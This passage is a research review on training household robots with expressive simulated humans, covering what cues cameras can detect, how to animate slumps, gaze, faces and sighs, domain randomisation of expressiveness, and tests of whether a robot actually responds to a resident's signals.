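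The researchers tested one version on a humanoid robot that passed people foam blocks for building pretend burgers. Eighteen people took part, but a mechanical fault led the researchers to discard one person's data. The frustration-aware robot finished the task in 9% less time and with 21% fewer spoken exchanges than two robots that ignored frustration, and people reported less frustration with it. The study is good evidence that the method spares people some questions, but weaker evidence that its estimates were right for each person, since a robot that asks less and learns faster would probably be less frustrating even if its estimates were wrong.

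The robot calculated frustration from its own questions and mistakes, not from anybody's face or posture. A simulator could use the same formulas to track frustration as a hidden state, but a designer would still have to connect that state to visible or audible behaviour. Gucsi and colleagues also recorded more than six hours of video, with face and pose data, so researchers could check which cues become more common as estimated frustration rises.

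A rough model of the person may be enough to start with. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained an assistant to ask questions, using simulated users with a simple rule for impatience. Some of what it learned carried over to real people. But the real users answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, an effect the rule was not designed to capture. The researchers suspect that people stop answering once they feel they have given enough useful information, so patience may depend on whether another question seems worthwhile. Patience may work similarly at home. A resident would probably forgive a robot that hurried past to save the photographs from spilled tea, but the small model adds as much annoyance for this as it does for the vacuum cleaner.

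### What a camera can see across a room

Whether the robot's sensors register a visible cue depends first on how large it appears. For a camera 640 pixels wide with a 60-degree view, an object of width $w$ at distance $d$ spans about

$$\frac{640\,w}{2\,d\,\tan 30^\circ} \approx \frac{554\,w}{d}$$

pixels, with both lengths in metres.

| What the camera sees | At 1 m | At 3 m | At 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
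| Shoulders, 45 cm wide | 249 | 83 | 50 |
| A hand sweeping 30 cm sideways | 166 | 55 | 33 |
| A face, 15 cm wide | 83 | 28 | 17 |
| A head dropping 10 cm in a slump | 55 | 18 | 11 |
| A brow moving 5 mm | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

If the resident turns 45 degrees away at 3 metres, their shoulders narrow from 83 pixels to about 59, which is easy to detect. A brow that moves by less than a pixel can still change the brightness of the pixels around it, but poor light or a moving camera could easily hide that change. The 15 cm face is also larger than the range of 11.7 to 13.2 cm that *Additive effects of emotional expression and stimulus size* gives for European faces, which would span only 22 to 24 pixels at 3 metres.

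Du and Martinez (2011), in *The resolution of facial expressions of emotion*, found that people's recognition of expressions suffered only when the image was smaller than 20 by 30 pixels. A face across the room is just above that size, which suggests that it is close to the limit.

In *Facial expression categorization predominantly relies on mid-spatial frequencies*, Charbonneau, Duncan and colleagues (2025) measured how fine a level of detail people use to recognise each expression, in cycles per face. One cycle is a light band and a dark band side by side. The useful detail centred on about 13 cycles for anger, 10 for sadness and 6 for happiness. An image needs at least two pixels per cycle, so a face 28 pixels wide can carry at most 14 cycles, and one 23 pixels wide fewer than 12. Sadness would still be recognisable at the smaller size, but much of the detail that identifies anger would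 be lost. In a second experiment, which simulated viewing distance, people recognised expressions best at 1.2 to 2.4 metres and much less well further away.

Charbonneau and colleagues showed participants still pictures of expressions at their peak, but a real resident may frown only slightly. So at 3 metres, a robot with this camera might recognise a full scowl but would probably miss a faint one. It could recognise happiness from much further away, because a 15 cm face at about 7 metres still spans 12 pixels, which is enough for 6 cycles. But a smile can also be a sign of frustration.

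A robot should be able to detect a person's direction, speed, posture and large gestures from across a room. To see slight facial movements, lowered eyelids and small eye movements, it has to be about a metre away, as when it hands somebody a cup. It can pick up sound wherever its camera points, but its motors or vacuum may drown out a sigh.

### Ranking the channels

Visibility alone isn't enough to rank the cues, because an easily visible cue may carry little information. In *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023) directly compared faces with spatial information. Sixty people in virtual-reality headsets followed a simulated robot through a warehouse. The robot usually led them efficiently, but sometimes it spun on the spot or went the wrong way. The simulation paused at intervals, and people rated the robot's competence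 from 1 to 5.

Online annotators then tried to guess the ratings from the eight seconds before each pause. Some saw an animated copy of the person's face. Others saw a plan of the scene showing everyone's positions and directions, the person's gaze, the obstacles and the robot's destination. A third group saw both. The researchers gave the same information to several machine-learning models. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was the most accurate on this rating. The table gives the average error in points.

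| | Face only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 1.74 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| Random forest | 1.43 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Random guesses | 1.73 | 1.75 | 1.81 |

The annotators did no better than chance when they saw only the face. The plan helped much more, but it also showed where the robot was supposed to be going, so an annotator could see that the robot was heading the wrong way without considering the person at all. The result is therefore better evidence that context helps than that body direction does. Faces did carry some information, since the random forest beat chance with them, and annotators were significantly better at guessing how clear the person had found the robot's intentions when they saw the face as well as the plan.

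*A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026) builds on the same recordings. It represents the follower and the nearby avatars only by their positions and orientations, which a household simulator could already supply. It uses these measurements to work out how the robot should change its behaviour when the follower thinks poorly of it.

#### Head direction as a stand-in for gaze

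Gaze would help a robot notice a change of plan, but at 3 metres the camera can't see small eye movements. Head direction is the obvious substitute. In *Head Pose for Object Deixis in VR-Based Human-Robot Interaction*, Higgins, Barron and Matuszek tested this substitute in a virtual kitchen. Fifteen people described six of the ten objects on a kitchen island, one at a time. The researchers used the direction of the headset to infer which object each person was looking at.

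The object closest to that direction was the right one 51% of the time, and the right one was among the closest three 86% of the time. BayesGaze, a method that accumulates evidence over time, picked the right object 61% of the time but had it in its top three only 82% of the time. The 61% may be slightly too high, because Higgins and colleagues chose the method's settings using data from the same 15 people. Accuracy varied greatly between objects. Picking the closest object identified the lettuce 98% of the time but almost never identified the mug, which was small and had larger objects around it.

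The researchers explain this by an earlier finding about real gaze. People turn their heads to look between objects more than about 20 degrees apart, but move only their eyes when the objects are closer together. For somebody in a chair, two things both 2 metres away must be about 70 cm apart to differ by 20 degrees. A robot could thus use head direction to work out whether the resident has turned towards the table or the television, but not which photograph they are looking at. That is probably enough for the evening scene, where the robot has to decide whether to leave the whole table alone. A real robot would do somewhat worse than the experiment, because it would have to estimate head direction from images instead of getting it from a headset.

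#### The order

The ranking below is based on how much each channel could reveal about the three hidden states, how far away the robot could detect it, and how much a designer would have to add to current simulators to include it.

| Channel | What it could reveal | Where it works | What a simulator would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Head and body direction | Interest in an object, avoidance of the robot | Across a room | Turns that are not just the start of a walk |
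| 2. Movement tempo and hesitation | Tiredness, second thoughts about a task | Across a room, over several seconds | Variable speed, pauses, changes of course |
| 3. Posture | Tiredness, low mood | Across a room | A few sitting and standing poses |
| 4. Refusing gesture | That the robot is unwelcome | Across a room, if the gesture is large | A wave or raised palm, and a rule for when it occurs |
| 5. Nonspeech sound | Annoyance, tiredness | In any direction, unless noise covers it | Recorded sounds and a simulated microphone |
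| 6. Facial action units | Many states, often ambiguously | Full expressions to about 3 m, slight ones to about 1 m | A moving face and sharper images |

This order is a judgement, and the studies here don't compare all six channels. The refusing gesture is the clearest signal in the table, but it ranks fourth because many people never make one and others make it only after the robot has annoyed them. Sound ranks low mainly because the household simulators described earlier don't give the robot sound from the person's body. In a simulator that already had audio, the sigh would rank third. Posture ranks below tempo because a slump has many other explanations and hesitation also helps with changes of plan.

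### A minimal set for each hidden state

A simulator doesn't need all six channels for every state. The sets below are a reasoned proposal that nobody has yet tested.

| Hidden state | Minimum cues | What distinguishes it from the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Annoyance at the robot | Turning away from the robot or watching it closely, a dismissive wave, and a sigh if the robot has a microphone | The cues increase after intrusions and fade when the robot withdraws |
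| Tiredness | Walking more slowly than usual, a slumped posture | The cues last all evening, whatever the robot does |
| Change of plan | Turning the head and body towards an object, hesitating or changing course, then taking hold of the object | The cues concern a particular object |

Together these sets use the first four channels in the ranking, with the sigh as the first addition, and none of them requires a moving face.

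The last column matters as much as the cues. A resident might turn away from the robot in any of the three states, but the states develop differently. If the robot backs off for a few minutes and the resident turns round again, annoyance becomes more likely. If the resident stays slumped, tiredness becomes more likely. If they turn towards the photographs, the robot should ask about the table. A policy can learn to test the resident's state like this only if the avatars respond when the robot withdraws as well as when it intrudes.

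Using several channels also makes up for the weakness of each. Suppose that in the living-room example a slump and a turn away each have a hit rate of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, and appear independently. With only one cue, the robot has a 38% chance of being unwelcome when the cue appears and a 14% chance when it doesn't. A robot that can ask should ask in both cases, so the cue doesn't change what it does. With two cues, the chance falls to 9% when neither appears, which would let the robot carry on without asking on 56% of evenings. The average score rises only from 0.5 to 0.52, but the resident answers less than half as many questions. The benefit shrinks if the cues tend to appear together, and disappears if they always do.

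### The case for including faces anyway

The visibility calculation assumes a modest camera. With 3,840 pixels across the same view, a face 3 metres away would span 166 pixels and a 5 mm brow movement more than five, though the robot would need to process these larger images quickly enough. Human eyes also do better than the assumed camera. *Simulated proximity enhances perceptual and physiological responses to emotional facial expressions* reviews mixed findings on distance, including a report that people could still recognise emotions at up to 100 metres. A simulator without faces might therefore suit current robots but be out of date for the next generation.

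Household robots also work close to people. A robot that hands somebody a cup or helps them put on a coat is within a metre of them, close enough to see a frown, and their body is doing little except the task. For some residents, the face may be the main source of signals at any distance. A person who uses a wheelchair has no walking pace in which a robot could notice a change, and someone who spends most of the day in bed may not be able to turn away.

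A stronger reason to include faces is that robots may need to learn when not to rely on them. A robot that starts out with a vision-language model may already associate a smile with approval, and training with blank-faced avatars would give it no reason to change that association. A simulator whose avatars sometimes smile when the robot has just made a mistake could teach it that a smile is not always permission to continue.

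The first facial channel could be very simple. In *Recognition of facial expressions from minimal five-point-light displays*, people saw only five moving points on a face and recognised several emotions more often than chance. They identified happiness 63% of the time, perhaps because the points included the mouth, but often confused fear with other emotions. An avatar with movable brows, eyelids and mouth corners might therefore be enough for close work, although smiles were again the easiest expression to recognise.

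## How can the signals be animated, and how realistic must they be?

The body cues in the minimal set are cheap to animate. A slump is a change to a few joint angles in the neck and back, and a simulator can add any fraction of it to the avatar's current pose:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + a\,\Delta$$

Here $\theta_0$ lists the joint angles the avatar would otherwise have, $\Delta$ is the difference between a full slump and sitting upright, and $a$ runs from 0 to 1. For a tired walk, the simulator can play a recorded walk more slowly. It must also slow the avatar's progress across the floor, or the feet will appear to slide.

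Making an avatar turn towards an object takes little more work. With inverse kinematics, a standard animation technique, a designer picks a target point and software calculates the joint angles that aim the head or hand at it. If the target is the table of photographs, the avatar can face it from anywhere in the room.

*CAESAR* (Islam, Mirzaiee and colleagues, 2022) used this technique to generate training images of people referring to objects. An avatar at a table with four to ten objects looks at one of them, points at it, or does both, while a sentence describes an object. The pointing hand follows a curve from its resting place to its furthest reach, passing through a point in between that the simulator shifts at random to vary the gesture. The timing and the arc come from motion-capture recordings, and a physics simulation adds gravity and momentum. The avatar turns and looks before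 it points, an order that would also suit a resident about to reach for a photograph.

In each of the larger dataset's roughly 1.37 million examples, a model must judge whether an avatar's words and its gaze or pointing refer to the same object. A model given only the words was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. CLIP, a widely used model that links images and text, was right 83% of the time when the avatar only looked, 77% when it only pointed and 75% when it did both. Four of the five models that used images did worse with both cues than with either one alone. Islam, Mirzaiee and colleagues suggest that the models could not separate the two cues. Designers therefore can't assume that adding a second cue to an avatar will help the robot.

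The researchers also showed 300 of the images to people online, with three people judging each image. The majority answer was right 81% of the time, so people could usually interpret the synthetic gestures. But *CAESAR* supplies examples for recognising gestures and doesn't let a robot practise responding to them. Pointing is also more deliberate than a slump. Some of the same researchers later recorded 66 real people describing objects to a robot. *Embodied Referring Expression Comprehension in Human-Robot Interaction* (Islam, Gladstone and colleagues, 2025) lists scripted interactions and synthetic environments among the limits of earlier datasets, including the researchers' own. The new recordings contain 13,990 interactions, about a hundredth of the number of examples the simulator produced.

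### Moving the face

A blendshape stores how far each point on the skin moves when one part of the face changes. The animated position of point $i$ is

$$v_i = v_i^0 + \sum_j b_j\, d_{ij}$$

where $v_i^0$ is its position on a neutral face, $d_{ij}$ is its movement when blendshape $j$ is at full strength, and $b_j$ is the current strength, from 0 to 1. If a full frown lowers part of the brow by 8 mm, a strength of 0.6 lowers it by 4.8 mm.

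ARKit, Apple's face-tracking software, defines 52 of these shapes, and other animation tools support the same set. Several correspond closely to action units. For example, increasing the two brow-lowering shapes roughly produces action unit 4, the brow movement in a scowl. *Learning When to Ask* (Cenacchi, Richards and Cao, 2025) used MetaHumans, lifelike characters for the Unreal game engine, because they provide this kind of control over the face, eyes, head and neck.

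SMPL-X, the body model behind Habitat's avatars, has expression parameters, usually ten. They come from a statistical analysis of face scans, and each one changes several parts of the face at once. A designer who wants to move only the brows has to search for a combination of parameters that comes close. Adding ARKit-style shapes to the same body would take more work at first but give direct control.

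Animating a face takes little computation. The SMPL-X skin has 10,475 points, so applying 52 shapes at 1,190 frames per second, Habitat's top speed with an avatar, takes about four billion operations a second. A modern graphics processor can do more than ten trillion. Redrawing the face adds to this, but rendering the sharper images that the robot needs to see it probably adds more. An image 3,840 pixels wide has 36 times as many pixels as a 640-pixel-wide image of the same shape.

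Software may still misread a face that moves correctly. Bottega, Steinmetz and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual Reality Platform to Develop and Test Applications on Human-Robot Social Interaction*, tried a facial-expression recogniser on their platform's avatars. They report, without figures, excellent accuracy for joy, sadness, surprise, anger and a neutral face, but poor performance for fear and disgust. The avatars may have shown fear and disgust badly, or the recogniser may be equally weak on real people. Testing it on photographs of real faces would have helped to separate these explanations. The good result for anger is encouraging for household robots, but a posed angry face is much easier to recognise than the slight frown of someone bothered by a vacuum cleaner.

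### Generating movement

A motion generator is a model that learns from recordings and then produces new movements from a description, a piece of speech or an emotion label. It could give a designer a thousand different tired walks instead of one. Many recent generators use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step. To follow a label $c$, such as "tired", they often combine two estimates of the noise:

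$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x) + g\,\big[\epsilon(x, c) - \epsilon(x)\big]$$

The first estimate, $\epsilon(x)$, ignores the label, and the second, $\epsilon(x,c)$, uses it. When the guidance strength $g$ is 1, the result is the second estimate alone. Higher values push the movement further towards whatever distinguishes tired people in the recordings, and very high values can make it look like a parody.

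The recordings used to train a gesture generator limit what it can do. *Incorporating Spatial Awareness in Data-Driven Gesture Generation for Virtual Agents* (2024) started from a dataset of people talking that contains mainly beat gestures. These are rhythmic hand movements that accompany speech, so a resident who sits down in silence makes none. The researchers found only one dataset that recorded both pointing movements and the positions of their targets, and they expanded its roughly 140 gestures to 1,160 clips. *Learning to Generate Pointing Gestures in Situated Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) instead combined imitation with reinforcement learning to teach a physically simulated figure to point. The figure's gestures looked natural and indicated their targets accurately, and the method handled new cases better than a leading generator trained only on examples.

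An observer can check a pointing gesture by seeing which object the finger picks out. Tired or annoyed movement is harder to check, and a model that generates it needs recordings with reliable emotion labels. These recordings often come from actors, who may exaggerate when they have to look tired for ten seconds. Generating movement by diffusion is also slower than playing a stored clip, so a designer would do better to generate a library of movements in advance.

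### Adding a sigh

To simulate a sigh, a designer needs a recording $s(t)$, a description $h(t)$ of how the room carries sound from the person to the robot, and the background noise $n(t)$. The microphone then receives

$$y(t) = (h * s)(t) + n(t)$$

where the star stands for convolution, which adds up the direct sound and all its delayed echoes. SoundSpaces, an audio extension for Habitat, already computes how sound travels through simulated rooms.

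The noise term matters most for a robot that vacuums. As an illustration, suppose a sigh measures 45 decibels at one metre. Sound in the open loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so the sigh reaches a robot three metres away at about 35. The robot could probably detect it in a quiet room with 30 decibels of background noise, but almost certainly not with a vacuum cleaner producing 70 decibels at the microphone. A simulator that left out the robot's own noise would train the robot to rely on sighs it can't hear while it works.

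A simpler option is to skip the audio and give the policy a flag whenever a simulated detector registers a sigh. The designer would set the detector's hit rate according to distance and whether the vacuum is running, so the approach is only as good as those rates. If the simulator uses real audio, it should include sighs from many people, because a robot trained on a single recording may learn to recognise that recording instead of sighs in general.

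### Putting a real person inside the avatar

A keyboard-controlled avatar, like those Habitat's volunteers used, doesn't show the operator's expressions, but a headset with inward-facing cameras can capture many of them. *XR3* (Wang, Belardinelli and Gienger, 2026) describes a system that uses a Quest Pro headset to measure 70 facial movements, each on a scale from 0 to 1, as well as gaze, head position and hand movements.

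An operator's movements animate a virtual robot in real time, while a participant wearing a second headset faces the robot. The robot's cartoon face uses only seven of the 70 facial measurements, including eye closure and lowered brows. The system also measures the participant's face and converts the results to action units. In one trial, the participant's cheeks and lip corners rose, as in a smile, after the robot first tapped their hand. If a real person's measurements animated a simulated resident instead, a robot in training could respond to that person's expressions. Wang, Belardinelli and Gienger were still running their pilot study, so they had no results on how people respond to the cues transferred to the robot.

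A webcam is cheaper than a headset but can introduce errors. *Examining the Effects of Human-Likeness of Avatars on Emotion Perception* (Zhang, Faruk and colleagues, 2025) describes transferring filmed expressions to avatars that included a human, a raccoon and a banana. It reports that the tracking software could misjudge the eyes of people who wear glasses or have small eyes, which made the avatar constantly blink or squint. A robot trained with such an avatar might learn to associate half-closed eyes with an operator's glasses.

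The main drawback of this route is that real people can't act faster than real time. At 30 steps a second, the 200 million steps over which Habitat's navigation policy kept improving would take about 1,850 hours. It is more realistic to record people and use the recordings later. *A Benchmark for Spatially Grounded Gesture Generation* (2026) builds on 6.7 hours of conversation between pairs of people in virtual reality, set in five rooms from the household simulator AI2-THOR. The recordings include full-body motion, gaze and speech. In 49% of the 4,211 references to objects, the speaker used a pronoun such as "it", so the listener often needed the speaker's body or the context to identify the object. Recordings keep these natural cues, but the people in them can't react to a robot added later.

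| Route | What it controls | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted clips and inverse kinematics | Posture, pace, head and body direction | An animator's time |
| Blendshapes | Brows, eyelids, mouth | Sharper images, and rules for when the face moves |
| Motion generator | Varied whole-body movement | Recordings with reliable labels |
| Simulated sound | Sighs and other nonspeech sounds | Recordings from many people, and a model of the noise |
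| A person in a headset | Face, gaze, head and hands together | The person's time |

### A clinical interviewer trained with expressive patients

The work of Cenacchi and colleagues is the closest existing case to a household robot trained with expressive avatars. They wanted to train Ameca, a humanoid robot, to screen people for depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. They used recorded clinical interviews to make 276 simulated patients with synchronised speech, facial action units, gaze and posture. They could also make small changes to a patient's behaviour, such as lowering the brows, turning the gaze away more often, or changing the slump of the shoulders or the tone of voice.

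Each simulated interview has 25 turns, one for each item on two standard questionnaires. The policy controls how soon to reply, how long to wait before stepping in, how often to give listener signals such as nods, how readily to interrupt, and how strongly to show these small social behaviours. It doesn't choose the questionnaire items. Its reward combines ten measures, such as how many of the required items the interview covers and how well the policy's timing suits the patient.

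One part of the training works against what a deferential robot needs. Cenacchi and colleagues take a situation $s_t$, make a copy $s_t'$ with slightly different nonverbal cues, and penalise the policy for acting differently in the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{cf} = \lambda_{cf}\,\big\lVert \pi_\theta(s_t) - \pi_\theta(s_t') \big\rVert_2^2$$

This penalty is sensible for an interviewer, since a trivial brow movement shouldn't disrupt the conversation. But a resident may show annoyance only through a small change in brow or posture, and the same penalty would train a household robot to ignore it.

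It is also unclear how much of the patients' behaviour the policy uses. In the paper's overview, the policy acts on speech, face and posture together, but the formal definition gives it only ten features of the interaction and ten weights for what a clinician cares about. Under that definition, a frown could matter only by changing one of the ten features. The paper also does not describe patients who look more annoyed because the robot has interrupted them, so a policy would be unable to learn that link.

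Cenacchi and colleagues compared three training methods, and the results suggest that responding to the patient made little difference. The cross-entropy method, one of the three, searches for a single set of five values and uses it whatever the patient does.

| Method | Can respond to the patient? | Final reward | Final rapport | Gain in rapport during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | No | 0.649 | 0.711 | 0.008 |
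| PPO | Yes | 0.640 | 0.652 | 0.110 |
| TD3, adapted by the researchers | Yes | 0.643 | 0.635 | 0.114 |

The method that ignored the patient finished with the highest reward and the best rapport, while TD3 had the best pace. The researchers emphasise how much TD3 improved, but it started from a lower level. Removing tone of voice from TD3's inputs caused small losses in rapport and pace, which is some evidence that it used the patients' voices.

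Cenacchi and colleagues tested their policy only in simulation, without real people. They plan trials in which a hidden person operates the robot or a clinician supervises it. Their work shows that researchers can build hundreds of expressive avatars and train a policy with them, but not that the policy learned to interpret the avatars' expressions or that anything it learned would carry over to a real patient.

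### Are more realistic people better training partners?

The obvious way to judge a simulated person is to compare it with real people. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) tested whether the simulated people closest to real ones also produce the best robot policies. They call a possible mismatch between realism and usefulness for training an "objective mismatch", a term from earlier research on reinforcement learning.

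In one task, highway driving, an automated car had to drive fast and safely among simulated drivers. In the other, object handover, a robot's hand had to reach the hand of a simulated person holding an object. The simulator reduced both hands to moving points.

Of the eight kinds of simulated driver, three followed hand-written rules with settings fitted to recordings of German motorways, three were neural networks trained on those recordings, and two accelerated and steered at random. Of the six kinds of handover partner, two moved along simple geometric paths, one produced variations on recorded human movements, and three were neural networks that reacted to the robot's hand.

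Jiang and colleagues trained a separate policy with each kind of simulated person, repeating each training run so that there were three in total. They then tested every policy with every kind of simulated person in its task, using versions fitted to recordings they had set aside for testing. Each policy's overall score was its average reward across these tests.

The researchers measured realism in several ways. Some measures, such as the Fréchet distance, compare the overall distribution of simulated movements with the human one. Density measures how closely simulated movements cluster around real ones, and coverage measures how much of the real variety they include. The researchers calculated these after compressing each movement into a few numbers with either principal component analysis (PCA) or a neural network. They also compared simple features, such as speed and acceleration, directly.

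Each measure then picked the simulated person that it rated most realistic. The regret of that choice is

$$\text{regret} = \frac{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{chosen}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}$$

where $R$ is the score of the policy trained with that person. A regret of 0 means that the measure picked the best training partner, and 1 means that it picked the worst.

| Measure of realism | Regret in driving | Regret in handover |
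|---|---|---|
| Simple features, averaged | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Coverage, with PCA | 0.00 to 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Fréchet distance, with PCA | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Density, with PCA | Mostly 0.01, but 0.85 in one version | 0.07 |

No measure was reliable across both tasks and all the ways of compressing the movements. When a neural network compressed them, the regret of the Fréchet distance on the driving task ranged from 0.00 to 0.85, depending only on the network's size.

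In handover, the partner that produced variations on recorded movements was the worst training partner of the six, although it had the most realistic simple features and looked humanlike to the researchers. In driving, a basic neural network ranked highest on the measure based on simple features, and it was the best training partner or within rounding error of the best, even though it had a crash rate of 63% and drove off the road even more often.

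This result may be partly due to the choice of test drivers. Most of the eight kinds crashed often, so a policy that had trained with erratic drivers had an advantage. But this can't be the whole explanation. One of the rule-based drivers almost never crashed, and when it served as the test, five policies that had trained with other drivers earned a higher average reward than the policy that had trained with it, which earned 26.9.

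Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult partners teach a policy to cope with more situations, if their behaviour still has some structure. The drivers that moved at random crashed the most, and the policies trained with them did poorly. The study used only eight drivers and six handover partners, so one unusual model can change the results for several measures at once. It is therefore better evidence that realism scores can mislead than that unrealistic simulated people are good for training.

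The study tested only movement. None of the simulated people had a face, a voice or a mood, and the final tests also used simulated people. The result plausibly extends to sighs and slumps, but that is an inference. An avatar with flawless skin and a natural walk could still look the same whether it was meant to be tired or rested.

How realistic an avatar must look also depends on what the policy receives. If separate software reduces the camera image to a head direction and the angle of the back, the policy receives no information about the avatar's skin or clothes. The simulator needs to reproduce the software's mistakes more than the person's appearance. When Cenacchi and colleagues replaced their MetaHumans with plainer avatars, the three training methods ranked in the same order of improvement. This is weak evidence that appearance matters little, because the order could stay the same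 even if every policy got worse. Appearance probably matters more for a robot that feeds whole images to a vision-language model, because most of the people in the model's training images were real.

### Exaggerated cues

Animators have long exaggerated expressions to make them clear, and a designer training a robot has a similar reason to do so. The robot's policy has to learn by trial and error that an avatar's slump predicts a lower reward for vacuuming. A large slump is easier to distinguish from the avatar's other movements, so the policy learns the connection in fewer simulated evenings. Exaggeration also helps when the simulated camera is poor.

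The robot may learn to recognise exaggerated signals rather than realistic ones. Suppose that a rested resident leans forward by 5 degrees on average and a tired one by 12, with a standard deviation of 5 degrees in both cases, and that rested and tired evenings are equally common. Using this cue alone, the robot would do best to treat any lean above 8.5 degrees as tiredness, and it would be right 76% of the time.

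Now suppose that the simulator's tired avatars lean forward by 35 degrees on average. The robot learns a threshold of 20 degrees and is right 99.9% of the time in simulation. But in the real home it recognises only about 5% of the tired evenings, because real people rarely lean that far. The designer could not foresee this failure from the robot's training score.

A designer could begin with large slumps and shrink them as the policy improves. Early training would then be easy, and the final threshold would suit smaller cues. But this works only if the designer knows roughly how small real cues are, and few measurements exist for people at home.

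### Varying how expressive the avatars are

Domain randomisation is a way to train a robot when the designer doesn't know the right settings. Jiang and colleagues explain that it exposes a policy to many different simulated environments so that the policy copes better with variation in the real one. Engineers often randomise friction, lighting or the weight of objects, and a designer could also randomise how expressive the simulated humans are.

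In the example, the simulator might give each avatar its own average lean when tired, from 8 to 35 degrees. The best threshold would then be about 12 degrees.

| Average lean of tired avatars in training | Threshold the robot learns | Real tired evenings recognised | Real rested evenings misread | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 degrees, as in the real home | 8.5 degrees | 76% | 24% | 76% |
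| 35 degrees | 20 degrees | 5% | 0.1% | 53% |
| 8 to 35 degrees, varying by avatar | 12 degrees | 50% | 8% | 71% |

The varied avatars give the robot most of the benefit of a perfectly matched simulator, even though the designer knew only a wide range. The robot still misses half of the evenings when the person is tired, so it should sometimes ask.

People also differ in their usual posture and in which channels they use. A simulator can represent the strength of one cue from avatar $i$ as

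$$x = \mu_i + a_i\,s + \text{noise}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the avatar's usual level, $s$ is how tired or annoyed it is, and $a_i$ is how strongly it shows that state in this channel. Each channel should have its own $a_i$, so that one avatar sighs loudly but sits upright and another slumps in silence. For some avatars, $a_i$ should be zero in every channel. A robot that meets such people in training can learn that the absence of a cue doesn't always mean that it is welcome.

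An avatar should keep the same values from one evening to the next. The policy can then learn each person's habits, if it has some memory of earlier evenings. If the simulator picked new values every few minutes, they would only add noise.

The designer must also vary expressiveness independently of appearance. If Habitat's female avatars happened to get the higher values of $a_i$, the robot could learn to take a slight slump seriously in a man and ignore it in a woman. Pairing each avatar with the full range of values would prevent this without adding animation work.

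## How would one test whether a robot has learned to respond to the signals?

Suppose a robot trained with expressive avatars is working in the living room when the resident sighs, turns away and drops into the chair. The robot clears the photographs, vacuums around the chair without touching it and leaves. It has finished every task and hit nothing, so it gets perfect scores for task success and collisions. It would have got the same scores with an object in the resident's place, so they don't measure whether it responded to the resident's signals.

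A low score is no more informative. A robot that stopped halfway may have responded to the sigh or got stuck on the rug. To find out, a tester has to change the signals and see whether the robot's behaviour changes with them. Four tests can do this together, and each rules out a different false explanation for behaviour that looks considerate.

### Removing the cue and swapping it

The first test is to run the same evening twice in the simulator. In one run, the avatar sighs, turns away and slumps. In the other, it walks to the same chair at the same moment and sits down normally. If the robot withdraws both times, it is responding to something other than these signals, such as the hour or anyone's arrival.

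AI models can do well on a test without relying much on the evidence they are supposed to use. Lan and Walter (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, removed a substantial fraction of the image data that vision-language models receive, and scores on a widely used benchmark fell only slightly. The questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) depended much more on the image. Six models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the image, but only 5% to 9% without it. If a robot has learned from the cue, removing the cue should similarly reduce how often it defers.

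The tester should replace the cue with something ordinary rather than blank it out. If the image goes black, the robot may act differently only because it never saw a black image in training.

One pair of runs is weak evidence when the simulator or the policy involves randomness. Suppose the tester runs 100 pairs, and in 65 of them the robot does the same thing with and without the cue. In 30 pairs it withdraws only when the cue is present, and in the other five only when the cue is absent. If the cue made no difference, those 35 pairs should split about evenly, and a split this lopsided would happen by chance in about one in 45,000 such tests. This calculation is McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results.

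A robot could still pass the first test by pausing whenever an avatar does anything unusual. The second test rules this out by changing only the avatar's cues, while the house, the chair and the photographs stay the same. If the avatar sighs and turns, the robot should withdraw. If the avatar walks slowly and slumps, the robot should work quietly. If the avatar looks and reaches towards the table, the robot should ask.

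*NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used this design with a simulated robot arm that takes its goal from brain signals recorded in monkeys. Three coloured cubes lie around the arm. The researchers demonstrated each layout in the training set three times, once with each cube as the target, so a policy that used only the scene would have a one-in-three chance of picking the right cube. When they replaced the brain signal with one recorded for a different direction and changed nothing else, the arm's choice of cube changed with the signal.

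In many scenes there was no cube in the new direction, so the arm would have failed whatever it had learned. Li and colleagues therefore report separately on the scenes where it could have picked up another cube. The living-room test needs the same care, since a look towards an empty table would reveal little about what the robot has learned.

People must also read the swapped cue as intended. In *When Words and Bodies Disagree* (2026), online volunteers watched videos of a virtual human whose body language either matched or contradicted its words, and the researchers compared how viewers perceived the character's attitude and emotions. A designer could test the "tired" and "annoyed" clips the same way. If viewers can't tell them apart, it would be unfair to fail the robot for treating them alike.

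### Unfamiliar avatars and real people

A robot that has memorised one slump from the motion library would pass both of those tests. The third test therefore uses avatars with styles of expression that the robot did not encounter in training, such as going still and answering in single words. The tester should report the results for each style separately, because a good average could hide the robot's failure with everybody who goes quiet.

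Even unfamiliar avatars behave according to their designer's ideas about people, so the robot may have learned those ideas rather than how real people behave. Only the fourth test, with real people, can rule this out. Participants would spend an evening with the robot, then report whether they had wanted it to carry on, work quietly, ask or leave at particular moments. The reports are needed because participants may adapt to the robot, as Habitat's volunteers did, so a smooth evening does not show that it responded to their signals.

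The robot's behaviour may influence the reports. Someone whose robot left politely may decide afterwards that they had wanted it to leave. To check for this, a tester can pick half the evenings at random and, on those evenings, substitute a robot that ignores cues, without telling participants which robot they have. If people report different wishes with the two robots, their reports depend partly on what the robot did.

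A tester can keep a robot from detecting signals, such as sighs, that can't be removed from a real person's behavior. *EDITH* (2026) describes a robot that follows people's gaze and gestures, using a view recorded from the person's own position. In one task, a gesture shows which muffins the robot should serve. The researchers compare the full system with versions that lack the person's view. A household tester could similarly switch off the robot's microphone on some evenings and check whether its behavior then matches the resident's reported wishes less closely.

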